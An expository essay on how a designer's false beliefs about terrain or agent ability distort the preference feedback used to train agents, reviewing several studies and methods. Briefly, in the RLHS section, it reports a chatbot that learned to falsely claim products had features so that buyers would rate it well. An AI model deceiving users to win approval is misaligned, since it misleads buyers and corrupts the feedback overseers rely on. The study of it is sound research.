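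In the second stage, participants read one of two messages, chosen at random. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe. The other described it as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Some people therefore learned that their ice was safe, and others that their grass was slippery. They rated the risk of a route beside the holes again, and then gave feedback in three games, which came in random order:

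- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the "off" game, modeled on switching off a robot, they placed obstacles on a planned route. Elfie's plan stayed the same up to the obstacle and changed from there.

The researchers scored each person's feedback by how close her routes came to the best routes for slippery ground and how far they were from the best routes for stable ground.

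Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. If she had walked past ten holes without slipping, those who had read that the ground was slippery would have started to doubt it, and the researchers could not have relied on the difference between the groups. The researchers excluded anyone who failed three times to answer two questions about this part of the rules.

### How much of the effect went through belief

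The message could change a person's feedback by changing how risky she thought the edges were, or in some other way, such as by making her want to please the researchers. *Mediation analysis* estimates these two parts separately, using two equations:

belief = a·message + other terms

feedback = b·belief + c′·message + other terms

Here a is the effect of the message on the slip rating, and b is the difference in feedback between people who read the same message but gave ratings one unit apart. The product a·b is the *indirect effect*, the message's effect on feedback through belief. The *direct effect*, c′, is the rest of the message's effect on feedback. The other terms adjust for the first-stage answers and, in the second equation, for the order of the games. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations.

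| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on belief (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of belief on feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a·b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The message's effects are negative because reading that the ground was stable lowered perceived risk and shifted feedback towards the short routes beside the holes. Averaged over the two landscapes, the indirect effect was −0.460, with a 95 percent interval from −0.649 to −0.283. The direct and indirect effects add up to about one standard deviation in each landscape, and belief accounts for 56 percent of that total on grass and 33 percent on ice.

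The effects did not differ significantly among the three types of feedback. A trial of this size could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives no reason to think that switching from comparisons to corrections would remove the influence of a false belief. The indirect effects in the two landscapes did not differ significantly either, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.641 to 0.102, so the difference could still be large.

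Shaheen and colleagues did not train an agent on the feedback, but we can work out what an algorithm with the matched-model assumption would infer from a single choice. Suppose the ground is slippery, but a participant thinks it is stable and picks a route that saves six steps by passing one tile beside a hole. The algorithm would assume she knew the ground was slippery and infer that saving six steps mattered more to her than a one-in-three chance of a fall. This would mean she would rather have Elfie fall than take 18 extra steps.

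### What else the message may have done

The direct effect is about as large as the indirect one, but some of the direct effect could be compliance. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which is close to telling people how to plan. The messages may also have changed how much people minded a fall, in which case the goal was not entirely fixed.

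Compliance usually has a small effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) varied what participants in 11 classic experimental tasks thought the researchers hoped for, and estimated bounds on the influence of compliance that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review of later evidence by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, also concludes that the likely impact is limited. The direct effects in the trial were 0.475 and 0.662, so compliance of the usual size would explain only a small part of them. However, a warning about danger may be a stronger cue than a hint about a hypothesis.

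Some of the direct effect may have come through differences in belief that the researchers didn't capture. They measured each person's belief after the message with a single rating on a five-point scale. As *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding* explains, random error in such a measure pushes its estimated effect towards zero, and the analysis then counts the missing part as direct effect. If 70 percent of the variation in ratings among people who read the same message reflected real differences in belief, correcting for the error would change the indirect effect on grass from −0.59 to −0.85 and the direct effect from −0.48 to −0.22.

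The indirect effect could also look too large because the researchers randomized the message but could not randomize the belief. If the warning alarmed some readers more than others, the alarm could have raised their slip ratings and also made them plan more cautiously, even if neither change caused the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* (Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that leaving out a variable of this kind biased the estimates from every method of analysis tested.

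The split between direct and indirect effects is therefore uncertain. The estimate of the total effect is more certain, because it relies only on the random assignment of the messages. A few lines about the ground changed people's feedback by about a standard deviation, while the cookie and the holes stayed the same.

That figure probably won't hold in other settings. Ninety-seven percent of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, their average age was 20, and they all worked on the same kind of grid. The two messages also described opposite extremes, whereas an engineer's misconception about friction may be slight. The researchers add that planning may be harder on slippery ground, which could also have affected the feedback.

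### When people see the outcome

Designers often watch their agents act, which the participants could not do. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching always helps. Someone who thinks the edge is dangerous may stop the agent whenever it gets close, and so never learn that the edge is safe.

Learning the outcome can change a person's feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked 200 people to use a chatbot to shop for a product that met a given requirement, such as an 8K screen. Half used a chatbot trained on the preferences of simulated customers who did not yet know how their purchases would turn out. Straight after the conversation, these participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. Once the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65. Their requirement had not changed, so the first rating must have depended on what they expected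 to receive.

In this case, the chatbot had caused the false beliefs. Its training rewarded it for pleasing customers before they knew the outcome, and it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The other participants used a chatbot trained on the preferences of simulated customers who had seen a simulated outcome first. These participants gave an average rating of 3.69 before they learned the real outcome and 3.71 afterwards.

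### How good a driver to imagine

A designer can also be wrong about the agent itself, like the person who preferred the cliff road because she expected perfect driving. To predict such preferences, Dandekar and colleagues score the actions in each clip by their advantages under the policy that the person imagines. Two older models have the same form. The standard one uses the rewards collected during the clips instead of advantages, so it ignores anything that might happen afterwards. The other uses advantages under the best possible policy, which amounts to assuming that the person expects a perfect agent.

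A designer's expectations about how the agent will act can change which action she prefers. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, where one move wins 1 point and the other loses 1. A designer who thinks the agent will find the winning move 90 percent of the time prefers the risky action, because she expects it to be worth 0.8. If the trained agent finds that move only 40 percent of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and her feedback has taught the agent to take an action that loses points on average. A designer who is too pessimistic makes the opposite mistake and teaches the agent to take the safe action when the risky one is worth more.

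Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about an agent's abilities as the one that leads a person comparing a fixed set of clips to give the preferences that train the best possible policy. She should usually assume the agent is perfect if training could make it so, but she may do better to assume it is less capable if it has noisy motors or too little data.

They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief:

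J(trained policy) ≥ J(best trainable policy) − δ/(1 − γ)

J is a policy's expected total reward, and δ is the designer's error about the value of one action. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error of 2 points, the agent loses at most 20 points. This limit assumes the agent spends all its time in the state where the designer misjudged the action. If it spends 5 percent of its discounted time there, the limit falls to 1 point.

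The proof covers single-step clips, preferences without random error, and an agent that learns a separate action for each state and obeys every preference. It measures her error against the true values of actions under the best trainable policy. When she makes several errors, the researchers put the largest into the formula. That seems to work only if the errors concern different states, because overrating one action and underrating its alternative in the same state would add up.

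They then tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and a simulated designer gave preferences based on her belief about how often it did so. The table shows the average reward of the trained agent.

| The designer assumes random moves | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
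| 0% of the time | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% of the time | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% of the time | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When the agent moved at random 30 or 50 percent of the time, the designer did best when she knew the correct rate. If she assumed a perfect agent, her preferences taught it to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell off. But the correct belief helped only modestly, and a belief closer to the truth was not always better, since a designer who assumed 10 percent random movement did worse in every column than one who assumed none, even when 10 percent was correct.

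### The car that crashed

In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook a slower car successfully. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car always drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

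People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good drive). The difference between the two video groups was small, with a *Cliff's delta* of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each video group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is.

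This evidence is weaker than the Elfie trial's. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 138, after removing those who failed attention checks and a few more to make the groups equal. They also kept only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A crash video could affect which answers people feel sure about, so the remaining answers may not be comparable between groups. The video could also remind people how terrible crashes are and make them value caution more, whatever they think of this car. Participants who saw the crash wrote more critically about the car's skills, according to ratings by the language model GPT-4. This suggests that their beliefs about the car changed, but what they wanted may have changed too.

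Even when we know what someone believes about an agent's ability, it can be hard to predict how that belief will affect their feedback. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put shapes into holes of the same color. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and 25 percent for the rest. When the arm took a direct path, people corrected the better robot earlier, with 14 percent of its path left on average, compared with 5 percent for the worse one. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and correct it later. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. But the worse robot also made three times as many errors, so its supervisors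 may have corrected it later because they were tired.

Wang and colleagues also report that people missed 11 percent of the worse robot's errors and 3 percent of the better one's, but their figures conflict. If people missed 11 percent of the worse robot's 48 errors and corrected almost none of its 16 successes, errors would make up about a quarter of the trials they didn't correct, not the 4 percent the paper reports.

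### Slippery ground or a clumsy elf

A belief about ability and a belief about dynamics can produce the same feedback. Someone who thinks Elfie is clumsy will keep her away from the holes, and so will someone who thinks the ground is slippery. A rating of how likely she is to slip doesn't distinguish the two beliefs.

Feedback doesn't change whether the ground is slippery, but an agent's ability depends partly on the feedback used to train it. A designer who watches the current agent and judges it correctly may therefore still be wrong about the agent that her preferences will produce.

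This also affects how to correct the belief, because a designer can learn about the ground once but needs to keep updating her beliefs about the agent as it improves. Dandekar and colleagues suggest alternating between training and collecting preferences, and showing people what the latest version does before they compare clips. They warn that the examples must be representative, since a developer who hid the agent's failures could use the same procedure to manipulate people's preferences.

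Even if nobody has corrected the designer's mistaken belief, the agent can take it into account. Suppose the designer expected the car to drive perfectly when she chose the cliff road. If the car accounts for this, it can infer that she wants to arrive quickly and safely. If it also accounts for its own wobble, it should take the long road.

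## The swapped switches: recovering expected outcomes instead of a reward

The car on the cliff road can correct for its designer's mistake only if it works out what she expected to happen. Most of the methods so far express her wishes as a reward and optimize it in the true model. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead propose that the agent work out which states the designer expected it to reach and which to avoid, without using a reward. It then looks for a policy that reaches and avoids those states in the true model.

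In their example, an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state, but she is mistaken about which switch leads there. If she rewards the agent for pressing the left switch, which leads to the unsafe state, an agent that optimizes her reward will end up there. This happens even though she knows exactly what she wants and the agent could easily reach the safe state.

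### What counts as an expectation

Mechergui and Sreedharan measure how often a policy visits a state by its *occupancy frequency*. This adds up the probability of being in the state at each time step, with later steps discounted:

x(s) = Σ γᵗ·P(the agent is in s at step t)

An *expectation* consists of a set of states, a comparison such as = or >, and a number k. A policy satisfies it if the comparison holds between the total frequency of those states and k. The supervisor's two expectations are ({safe}, >, 0) and ({unsafe}, =, 0). With other values of k, the same notation can express a wish such as "spend little time near the stairs". Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that these numbers can represent what people hope for, not that people think in them.

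The supervisor's reward for pressing the left switch is human-sufficient because it meets her expectations in her own model, but it is misspecified because it violates them in the true model. A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it satisfies all the designer's expectations in the true model. Pressing the right switch is expectation-aligned, although it earns nothing under the supervisor's reward. The agent must find an expectation-aligned policy or recognize that none exists.

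### Can one reward suit both models?

In their first theorem, Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there are cases where the designer's model differs from the true one and every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In the switches example they use for the proof, any reward the supervisor would accept must favor the left switch, but any reward that works must favor the right one. They conclude that no single "true" reward holds in both models, and that this rules out inverse reward design.

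The proof works only if the reward attaches to pressing a switch. Let L and R be the rewards for pressing left and right, and let V(safe) and V(unsafe) be the total rewards the agent collects after it arrives in each end state. The supervisor believes that left leads to safety, so she will accept the reward only if

L + γ·V(safe) > R + γ·V(unsafe)

In the true model, the agent presses the right switch only if

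R + γ·V(safe) > L + γ·V(unsafe)

Adding the two conditions gives V(safe) > V(unsafe). If the end states have no reward, both values are zero and the conditions contradict each other. But if the reward is 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for everything else, both conditions hold. The supervisor would approve of this reward, expecting the agent to press left, but the agent would press right.

In the example, the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. The paper attaches rewards to actions taken in states, which seems to rule out a reward for being safe. The paper also calculates a state's frequency by adding up the actions taken there, so the safe state would always have a frequency of zero, and no policy could satisfy the expectation of reaching it. The agent therefore needs at least one action in the safe state, such as waiting, which the designer can then reward.

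An earlier version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), sketches a different proof. The designer wants the agent to visit one of several states. In her model, some of these states lead the agent to slip into a forbidden state, and in the true model the others do. This proof doesn't establish the theorem either, because she could reward all the acceptable states and penalize the forbidden one heavily enough to outweigh those rewards.

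The theorem is still true, but it needs another example. Suppose a hospital robot must stop at a wash station and then go to a ward, where it stays. At the entrance, the left switch sends it to the station and the right switch sends it straight to the ward. At the station, left sends it to the ward and right keeps it there. The designer again mistakes each switch for the other. Let w be the reward for each step in the ward, and let a and b be the rewards for pressing left and right at the station.

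In each model, the reward must make the robot go to the station first and then leave it. Adding the two models' conditions for going to the station gives a + b > 2w, and adding their conditions for leaving gives a + b < 2w. The average reward for the switches at the station would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for the ward, so no reward on states and actions works in both models. For either model alone, the designer could simply reward the robot for pressing whichever switch leads from the station to the ward.

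A richer reward solves the problem even here. The designer could reward the robot for the step from the station to the ward, whichever switch it pressed. She could also reward it for being in the ward, provided the robot records whether it has washed and the reward depends on that record. A reward on states alone, without such a record, cannot express her wish in either model. The guarantee that Fu and colleagues proved for state-only rewards therefore doesn't help, since it assumes the intended reward is state-only too.

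The theorem therefore affects rewards that can depend on actions but not on their results. It also affects cases where the designer cares about a sequence of states but the reward does not depend on the sequence. Written rewards often have the first problem because people reward means as well as ends, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

This weakens the case against inverse reward design. An agent that knows the supervisor has the switches reversed can infer from her reward for pressing left that she values the safe state, and then press right. The method only needs the candidate rewards to include one that expresses what she wants in both her model and the agent's, so it fails if all the candidates are rewards for pressing switches.

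*Distill* (2026) describes a more direct way to separate actions from outcomes. After a user lays out a task step by step, the system asks whether she cares about the robot performing each action or only about the action's result. If she wants a doctor to have some ibuprofen and doesn't mind who brings it, the robot can ask a nurse to deliver it. The supervisor would presumably say that she cares only about the result of pressing left. To use her answer, the agent would have to look up that result in *her* model, because in the true model pressing left leads to the unsafe state.

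### Asking where the two models conflict

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm takes the designer's model as given. It handles expectations about which states she requires the agent to visit and which she forbids it from visiting. It also assumes that her reward is human-sufficient and that she expects the agent to follow an optimal policy, though she may not know which one.

The designer's forbidden states must be among those that no optimal policy in her model visits, because she would have rejected the reward if an optimal policy visited a forbidden state. Likewise, her required states must be among those that every optimal policy in her model visits. The never-visited and always-visited states will usually both include many that she doesn't care about.

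The algorithm finds the two sets with *linear programs*, which maximize a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The variables are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the agent takes action a in state s. For every state, they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ·Σ x(s′, a′)·T(s|s′, a′)

The left side adds up the visits to s. On the right, start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the sum counts discounted arrivals from all states s′. T is the designer's model. To test whether a state might be forbidden, the program maximizes visits to that state while keeping the total reward at its maximum. If the result is zero, no optimal policy goes there. To test whether a state might be required, the program sets visits to that state to zero and checks whether any policy can still earn the maximum reward.

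Another linear program then uses the true model to look for a policy that visits every state in the required set and none in the forbidden set. If one exists, the robot follows it without asking any questions. If not, the program finds the policy that violates these conditions least, and the robot asks about the states where that policy violates them: "do I need to avoid this state?" or "do I need to visit it?" If she says yes, the condition becomes a firm constraint; otherwise, the robot drops it. The process repeats until the robot finds a policy that meets the conditions or discovers that the firm constraints are impossible to satisfy.

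The published formula for this program mistakenly constrains the frequency of a required state only to be at least zero, which is true of every policy. The frequency should be *above* zero, and in practice a linear program would need a small positive minimum.

### A grid of eight cells

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a robot starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 4, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right.

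| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The designer gives it 10 points for reaching cell 4 and −1 for each step. She also wants it to stay out of cell 7, where the paint is wet, but she doesn't mention this because she expects it to go straight along the top row. She doesn't know there is a wall between cells 1 and 2.

With the wall in place, the robot has three shortest routes, each five steps long: 1-5-6-2-3-4, 1-5-6-7-3-4 and 1-5-6-7-8-4. The written reward is the same for all three, but two of them cross the wet paint, so the reward is misspecified.

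In the designer's model, the only optimal policy visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. These form the required set, and cells 5, 6, 7 and 8 form the forbidden set. In the true model, the route through 5, 6, 2 and 3 violates two conditions, because it enters cells 5 and 6. The other two routes violate four and six conditions. Staying in cell 1 would violate three, because the robot would miss cells 2, 3 and 4.

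If we count each violation equally, the robot picks the first route and asks whether it needs to avoid cells 5 and 6. The designer says no to both, and it sets off. It has kept out of the wet paint without ever asking about paint or about cell 7. (The published program adds up frequencies instead of counting cells, so it might ask in a different order.)

Suppose instead that the wet paint is in cell 6. The designer says the robot must avoid that cell, but every route to the goal passes through it. The robot's best remaining option is to stay where it is and miss cells 2, 3 and 4, so it asks her whether it needs to visit them. When she says it must reach cell 4, the robot can tell her that it can't do what she wants.

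The same procedure helps the delivery robot. Its designer penalized the corridor and expected the robot to cross the yard and arrive with a dry parcel. In the true model, the yard route violates two conditions, because the parcel arrives wet and never arrives dry. The corridor route also violates two, because the robot enters the corridor and misses the yard. The robot therefore can't tell from the two models which route she would prefer, just as it couldn't tell from her penalty when it was certain of her mistake. But it can use the models to work out what to ask her. If she says that it needn't avoid the corridor or visit the yard, it can use the corridor.

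The wording of the question matters, because a designer who still thinks the corridor is wet may say that the robot must avoid it. A better question is whether she would mind the robot using the corridor if the parcel stayed dry.

This method doesn't have to work out how much the designer values each outcome, but it can't weigh one outcome against another. A rule that forbids every wet state can't express that she would accept a few drops of rain on the parcel to save an hour. The method also assumes that she considered every optimal policy in her model. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for a designer who may have had any reasonably good policy in mind. The forbidden set then includes every state that at least one such policy avoids, and the required set includes every state that at least one visits. Both sets grow, so the robot has more to ask about.

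### Results in five simulated worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with five random layouts for each of four sizes. In each, the designer wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen cells. Her model contained an error:

- In Walkway, she did not know that the robot could use a moving walkway.
- In Obstacles and Puddle, she was wrong about the obstacles or the terrain.
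- In Four Rooms, she thought the robot couldn't use certain doors.
- In Maze, she was wrong about which paths were open.

The table shows the average number of questions the robot asked and the average number of expectations that a simplified version of inverse reward design violated.

| World | Grid size | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations violated by the simplified method |
|---|---|---|---|
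| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four Rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 5 × 5 | 3 | 1.13 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

The robot only ever needed to ask about a small part of a large grid. In the 11 × 11 Walkway, for example, it asked about 14 of the 121 cells on average. The slowest problems took less than four minutes on average. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour.

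The algorithm violates no expectations, but that follows from its assumptions. The researchers gave it the designer's exact model, a program answered every query correctly, and the designer's wishes took exactly the form the algorithm assumes.

The comparison provides little evidence about inverse reward design, because the simplified version neither inferred a probability for each possible reward nor planned cautiously. The researchers gave it the same required and forbidden sets, assigned a high reward to every state in the required set and a negative reward to every state in the forbidden set, and optimized the total. It couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mainly shows how much the questions help. The experiments also used rewards that depended only on states, and in the switches example, one such reward function suits both models.

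### Tea from the top shelf

A designer may give the agent a plan as well as a goal, and the plan is further evidence of what she expects. An earlier paper, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She tells the robot to fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

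The robot can still imagine carrying out the designer's plan in her model and look at the final state. In that state, the tea is ready and contains good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used it. Her full goal must be some part of this state. If the robot can bring about all of it in another way, it does so without needing to ask her anything. Otherwise, it needs to know which parts she cares about.

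To decide what to ask, the robot first estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of her goal:

P(f is part of her goal) ∝ exp(−β·|cost of her plan − cost of the cheapest plan for tea and f|)

It calculates both costs in her model. Her plan has five steps. If she wanted only her tea and the ladder by the cupboard, four steps would be enough: fetch the ladder, put it in place, take the nearest leaves and make the tea. With β set to 1, the fact that the ladder is by the cupboard therefore gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. Getting the good leaves and having used the ladder each take all five steps in her model, so both get a weight of 1. Her extra effort is evidence of what she wants, much as the student's detour on the campus was.

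The robot can't use the ladder, so it needs to ask her whether that matters. If she says it doesn't, the robot can look for another way to reach the good leaves. The algorithm is cautious about anything it hasn't asked about, so the robot may also drag the ladder to the cupboard and leave it there. Over ten runs of this example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average.

Asking her whether tea is all she wants would probably not help. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water, because they can't imagine it made without water. But anyone can answer the question "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

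They tried the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. In each, they hid one part of the goal from the robot and made the user's model too optimistic by deleting some of the conditions and side effects of actions. In 13 of the problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected, so it asked no questions. One of these had 69 facts that might have been part of the user's goal. But in the five block-stacking problems, which each had only three to eight such facts, the robot asked about nearly all of them.

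Language models can also try to infer hidden goals from a plan. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her checking account and overdraws the account. To test whether models could anticipate such wishes, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems in which the user was wrong about the starting situation. They gave each model the user's version of the situation, the true version, the user's plan and part of the user's goal, and asked it to name the full goal.

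The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified between 44 and 75 percent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It found all of them without adding any false ones in 15 to 56 percent of the problems it completed. None of the models asked questions unless the prompt told them to, but when they were told to, their performance improved greatly on some types of problem. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better. The researchers also chose the hidden goals at random, so the models couldn't use common sense about what people usually want.

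### What the tourist didn't mention

All these methods need to know the designer's model. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax this requirement. They imagine a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. She expects to travel above ground, cross the river and pass through the city center. She would like to see both but doesn't mention them because she thinks every route passes them. The agent knows about the metro, which would take her to the museum without passing either.

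Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route from the start to the goal goes through it. They assume anything the tourist wants to see but didn't mention must be a bottleneck in her model, since she would have mentioned any sight she thought the agent might miss. The river and the city center are bottlenecks on her mental map, but not on the agent's.

The agent doesn't know her map, so it starts with a set of candidate maps. On each map, it tests a place by putting a large penalty on it and a small reward on the museum. If some route still earns a positive total, that route avoids the place, so the place isn't a bottleneck. The agent then collects the bottlenecks from all the maps as possible unstated goals.

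There may be infinitely many candidate models if they differ in the probabilities of each action's outcomes. But bottlenecks depend only on which outcomes are possible. The algorithm therefore replaces an action that has three possible outcomes with three actions that each reliably produce one of them. This leaves a finite number of models to check, with the same bottlenecks as before.

Next, the agent works out which of these places it can include together in one trip. To do so, it adds a record of the places visited to each state, and rewards reaching the museum only if the record is complete. This is the kind of reward that would have solved the problem of the wash station. If one trip can include every place, the agent doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it chooses questions so as to minimize the expected total cost of asking. For a place s, this cost is

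Q(s) = C(s) + P(yes)·V(yes) + P(no)·V(no)

C(s) is the cost of asking whether the tourist wants to see s, and each V is the expected cost of the questions that remain after a yes or a no. V is zero once the agent knows that it can include everything she might still want, or that it can't include something she does want. The method treats the two answers as equally likely.

Suppose there are three possible sights, a bridge, a city gate and a square, and there is a 50 percent chance that she wants to see each one. The bridge is closed, and there is time for the gate or the square but not both. If the agent asks about the bridge first and she wants to cross it, no suitable route exists and the agent can stop. If she doesn't, the agent asks about the gate, and it needs to ask about the square only if she wants to see the gate. The agent asks 1.75 questions on average this way, compared with 2.25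 if it starts with the gate and 3 if it asks about everything. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always best to start with places the agent can't reach, because it has to ask about them unless another answer has already shown that the trip is impossible.

They tested the method on four kinds of grid, mostly with 20 candidate models. The table compares the average number of questions the method needed with the number needed to ask about every bottleneck.

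| Grid size | Questions chosen by the method | Questions about every bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.0–3.3 | 3.7–4.8 |
| 6 × 6 | 3.2–4.3 | 3.7–7.7 |
| 8 × 8, except Four Rooms | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 × 8, Four Rooms | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The savings were largest in the 8 × 8 grids, except in Four Rooms, where there were none. But the researchers ran only three trials for each setting, and several of the differences in the 6 × 6 grids could be due to chance. In the 8 × 8 grids, narrowing down the possibilities took more than five minutes. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether real users leave out only what they consider inevitable.

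That assumption is stricter than Mechergui and Sreedharan's. In the grid of eight cells, the designer knew that the robot could take the bottom row, but trusted it to take the shortest route. The only bottlenecks in her model are the start and the goal, so Tulli and colleagues' method would produce no questions for her, and the robot might drive through the wet paint. The method also identifies only places that a person wants to visit, so it would miss her wish to avoid cell 7 even if she had thought the robot couldn't reach it.

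It can also miss a wish that several places could satisfy. Suppose the tourist's map shows two routes to the museum, one past the cathedral and one past the castle, and she would be happy to see either. She doesn't mention this because she thinks she is bound to see one of them. Neither place is a bottleneck, so the agent wouldn't ask about them and might take her by metro. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition can express her wish as ({cathedral, castle}, >, 0), since an expectation can apply to a set of states. But their algorithm handles states one at a time, so it would miss the wish too if she thought the two routes were equally good.

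## The treasure grid: separating what people want from what they predict

The tourist's agent didn't know her map, but it still needed a set of candidate maps to reason about. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use no maps and instead ask a person to compare short clips of a robot's behavior that end before the task is over. The robot uses the person's choices to estimate a reward for what happens during a clip and, separately, one number for each state that sums up what the person expects to follow. The person's false beliefs go into the second estimate, which the robot can discard.

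In the example, a designer wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. She prefers B if she knows the left edge is a dead end, but she prefers A if she wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

### Three ways to score a clip

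Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure adds 10 and ends the task. Clip A ends in cell 1 and clip B in cell 4. Let V(s) be the total reward the designer expects from cell s onwards. If she knows the row has ends, V(1) is 4, because the treasure is six steps away. If she thinks it wraps around, V(1) is 9, because she expects a single step to the left to reach the treasure.

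The most common model of such choices, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made popular, scores a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a score based on how far each action falls short of the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy call the positive version of this score the *cumulative advantage*. When every action has a certain result, it equals

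partial return + V(last state) − V(first state)

The *bootstrapped return*, which Marklund and Van Roy favor, is

partial return + V(last state)

| Score | Clip A, if she knows the row has ends | Clip B, if she knows the row has ends | Clip A, if she thinks it wraps around | Clip B, if she thinks it wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
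| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

If clip A scores d points more than clip B, each model predicts she will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Partial return gives 0.73 whatever she believes, which makes no sense for someone who knows A leads to a dead end. The other two scores both give 0.95 if she thinks the row wraps around and 0.12 if she knows it doesn't. They agree because both clips start in the same cell, so subtracting V(2) from both clips' scores leaves d unchanged. These two models differ in how a learner uses them to explain her choices.

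### Where the false belief ends up

A learner that assumes cumulative advantage first works out the advantage the designer sees in each action. She thinks pressing "left" in cell 1 fetches the treasure, so for her that action has an advantage of zero, the highest possible. In the real row, which the learner models correctly, it only bumps the robot against the edge. Under the matched-model assumption, the learner looks for a reward that would make her advantages correct in the real row, so it infers that she likes the bumping.

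One reward that fits is the list of her advantages. Under this reward, a robot that goes left and pushes against the edge forever gets a total of 0, while one that walks to the treasure gets −3, because her false belief is now built into the reward.

The same substitution would do no harm if the beliefs were correct. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies learners that treat advantages as rewards. It finds that exact advantages preserve the best policy, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly.

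A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the designer's high opinion of the left edge to the value function V instead of the reward. It can set V(1) to 9 while keeping the reward at −1 per step and 10 for the treasure. It then discards V and uses the reward to plan in the true model, which sends the robot five steps to the right.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, so that she prefers whichever future has more expected reward in the long run. They model these futures as going on forever and possibly involving chance.

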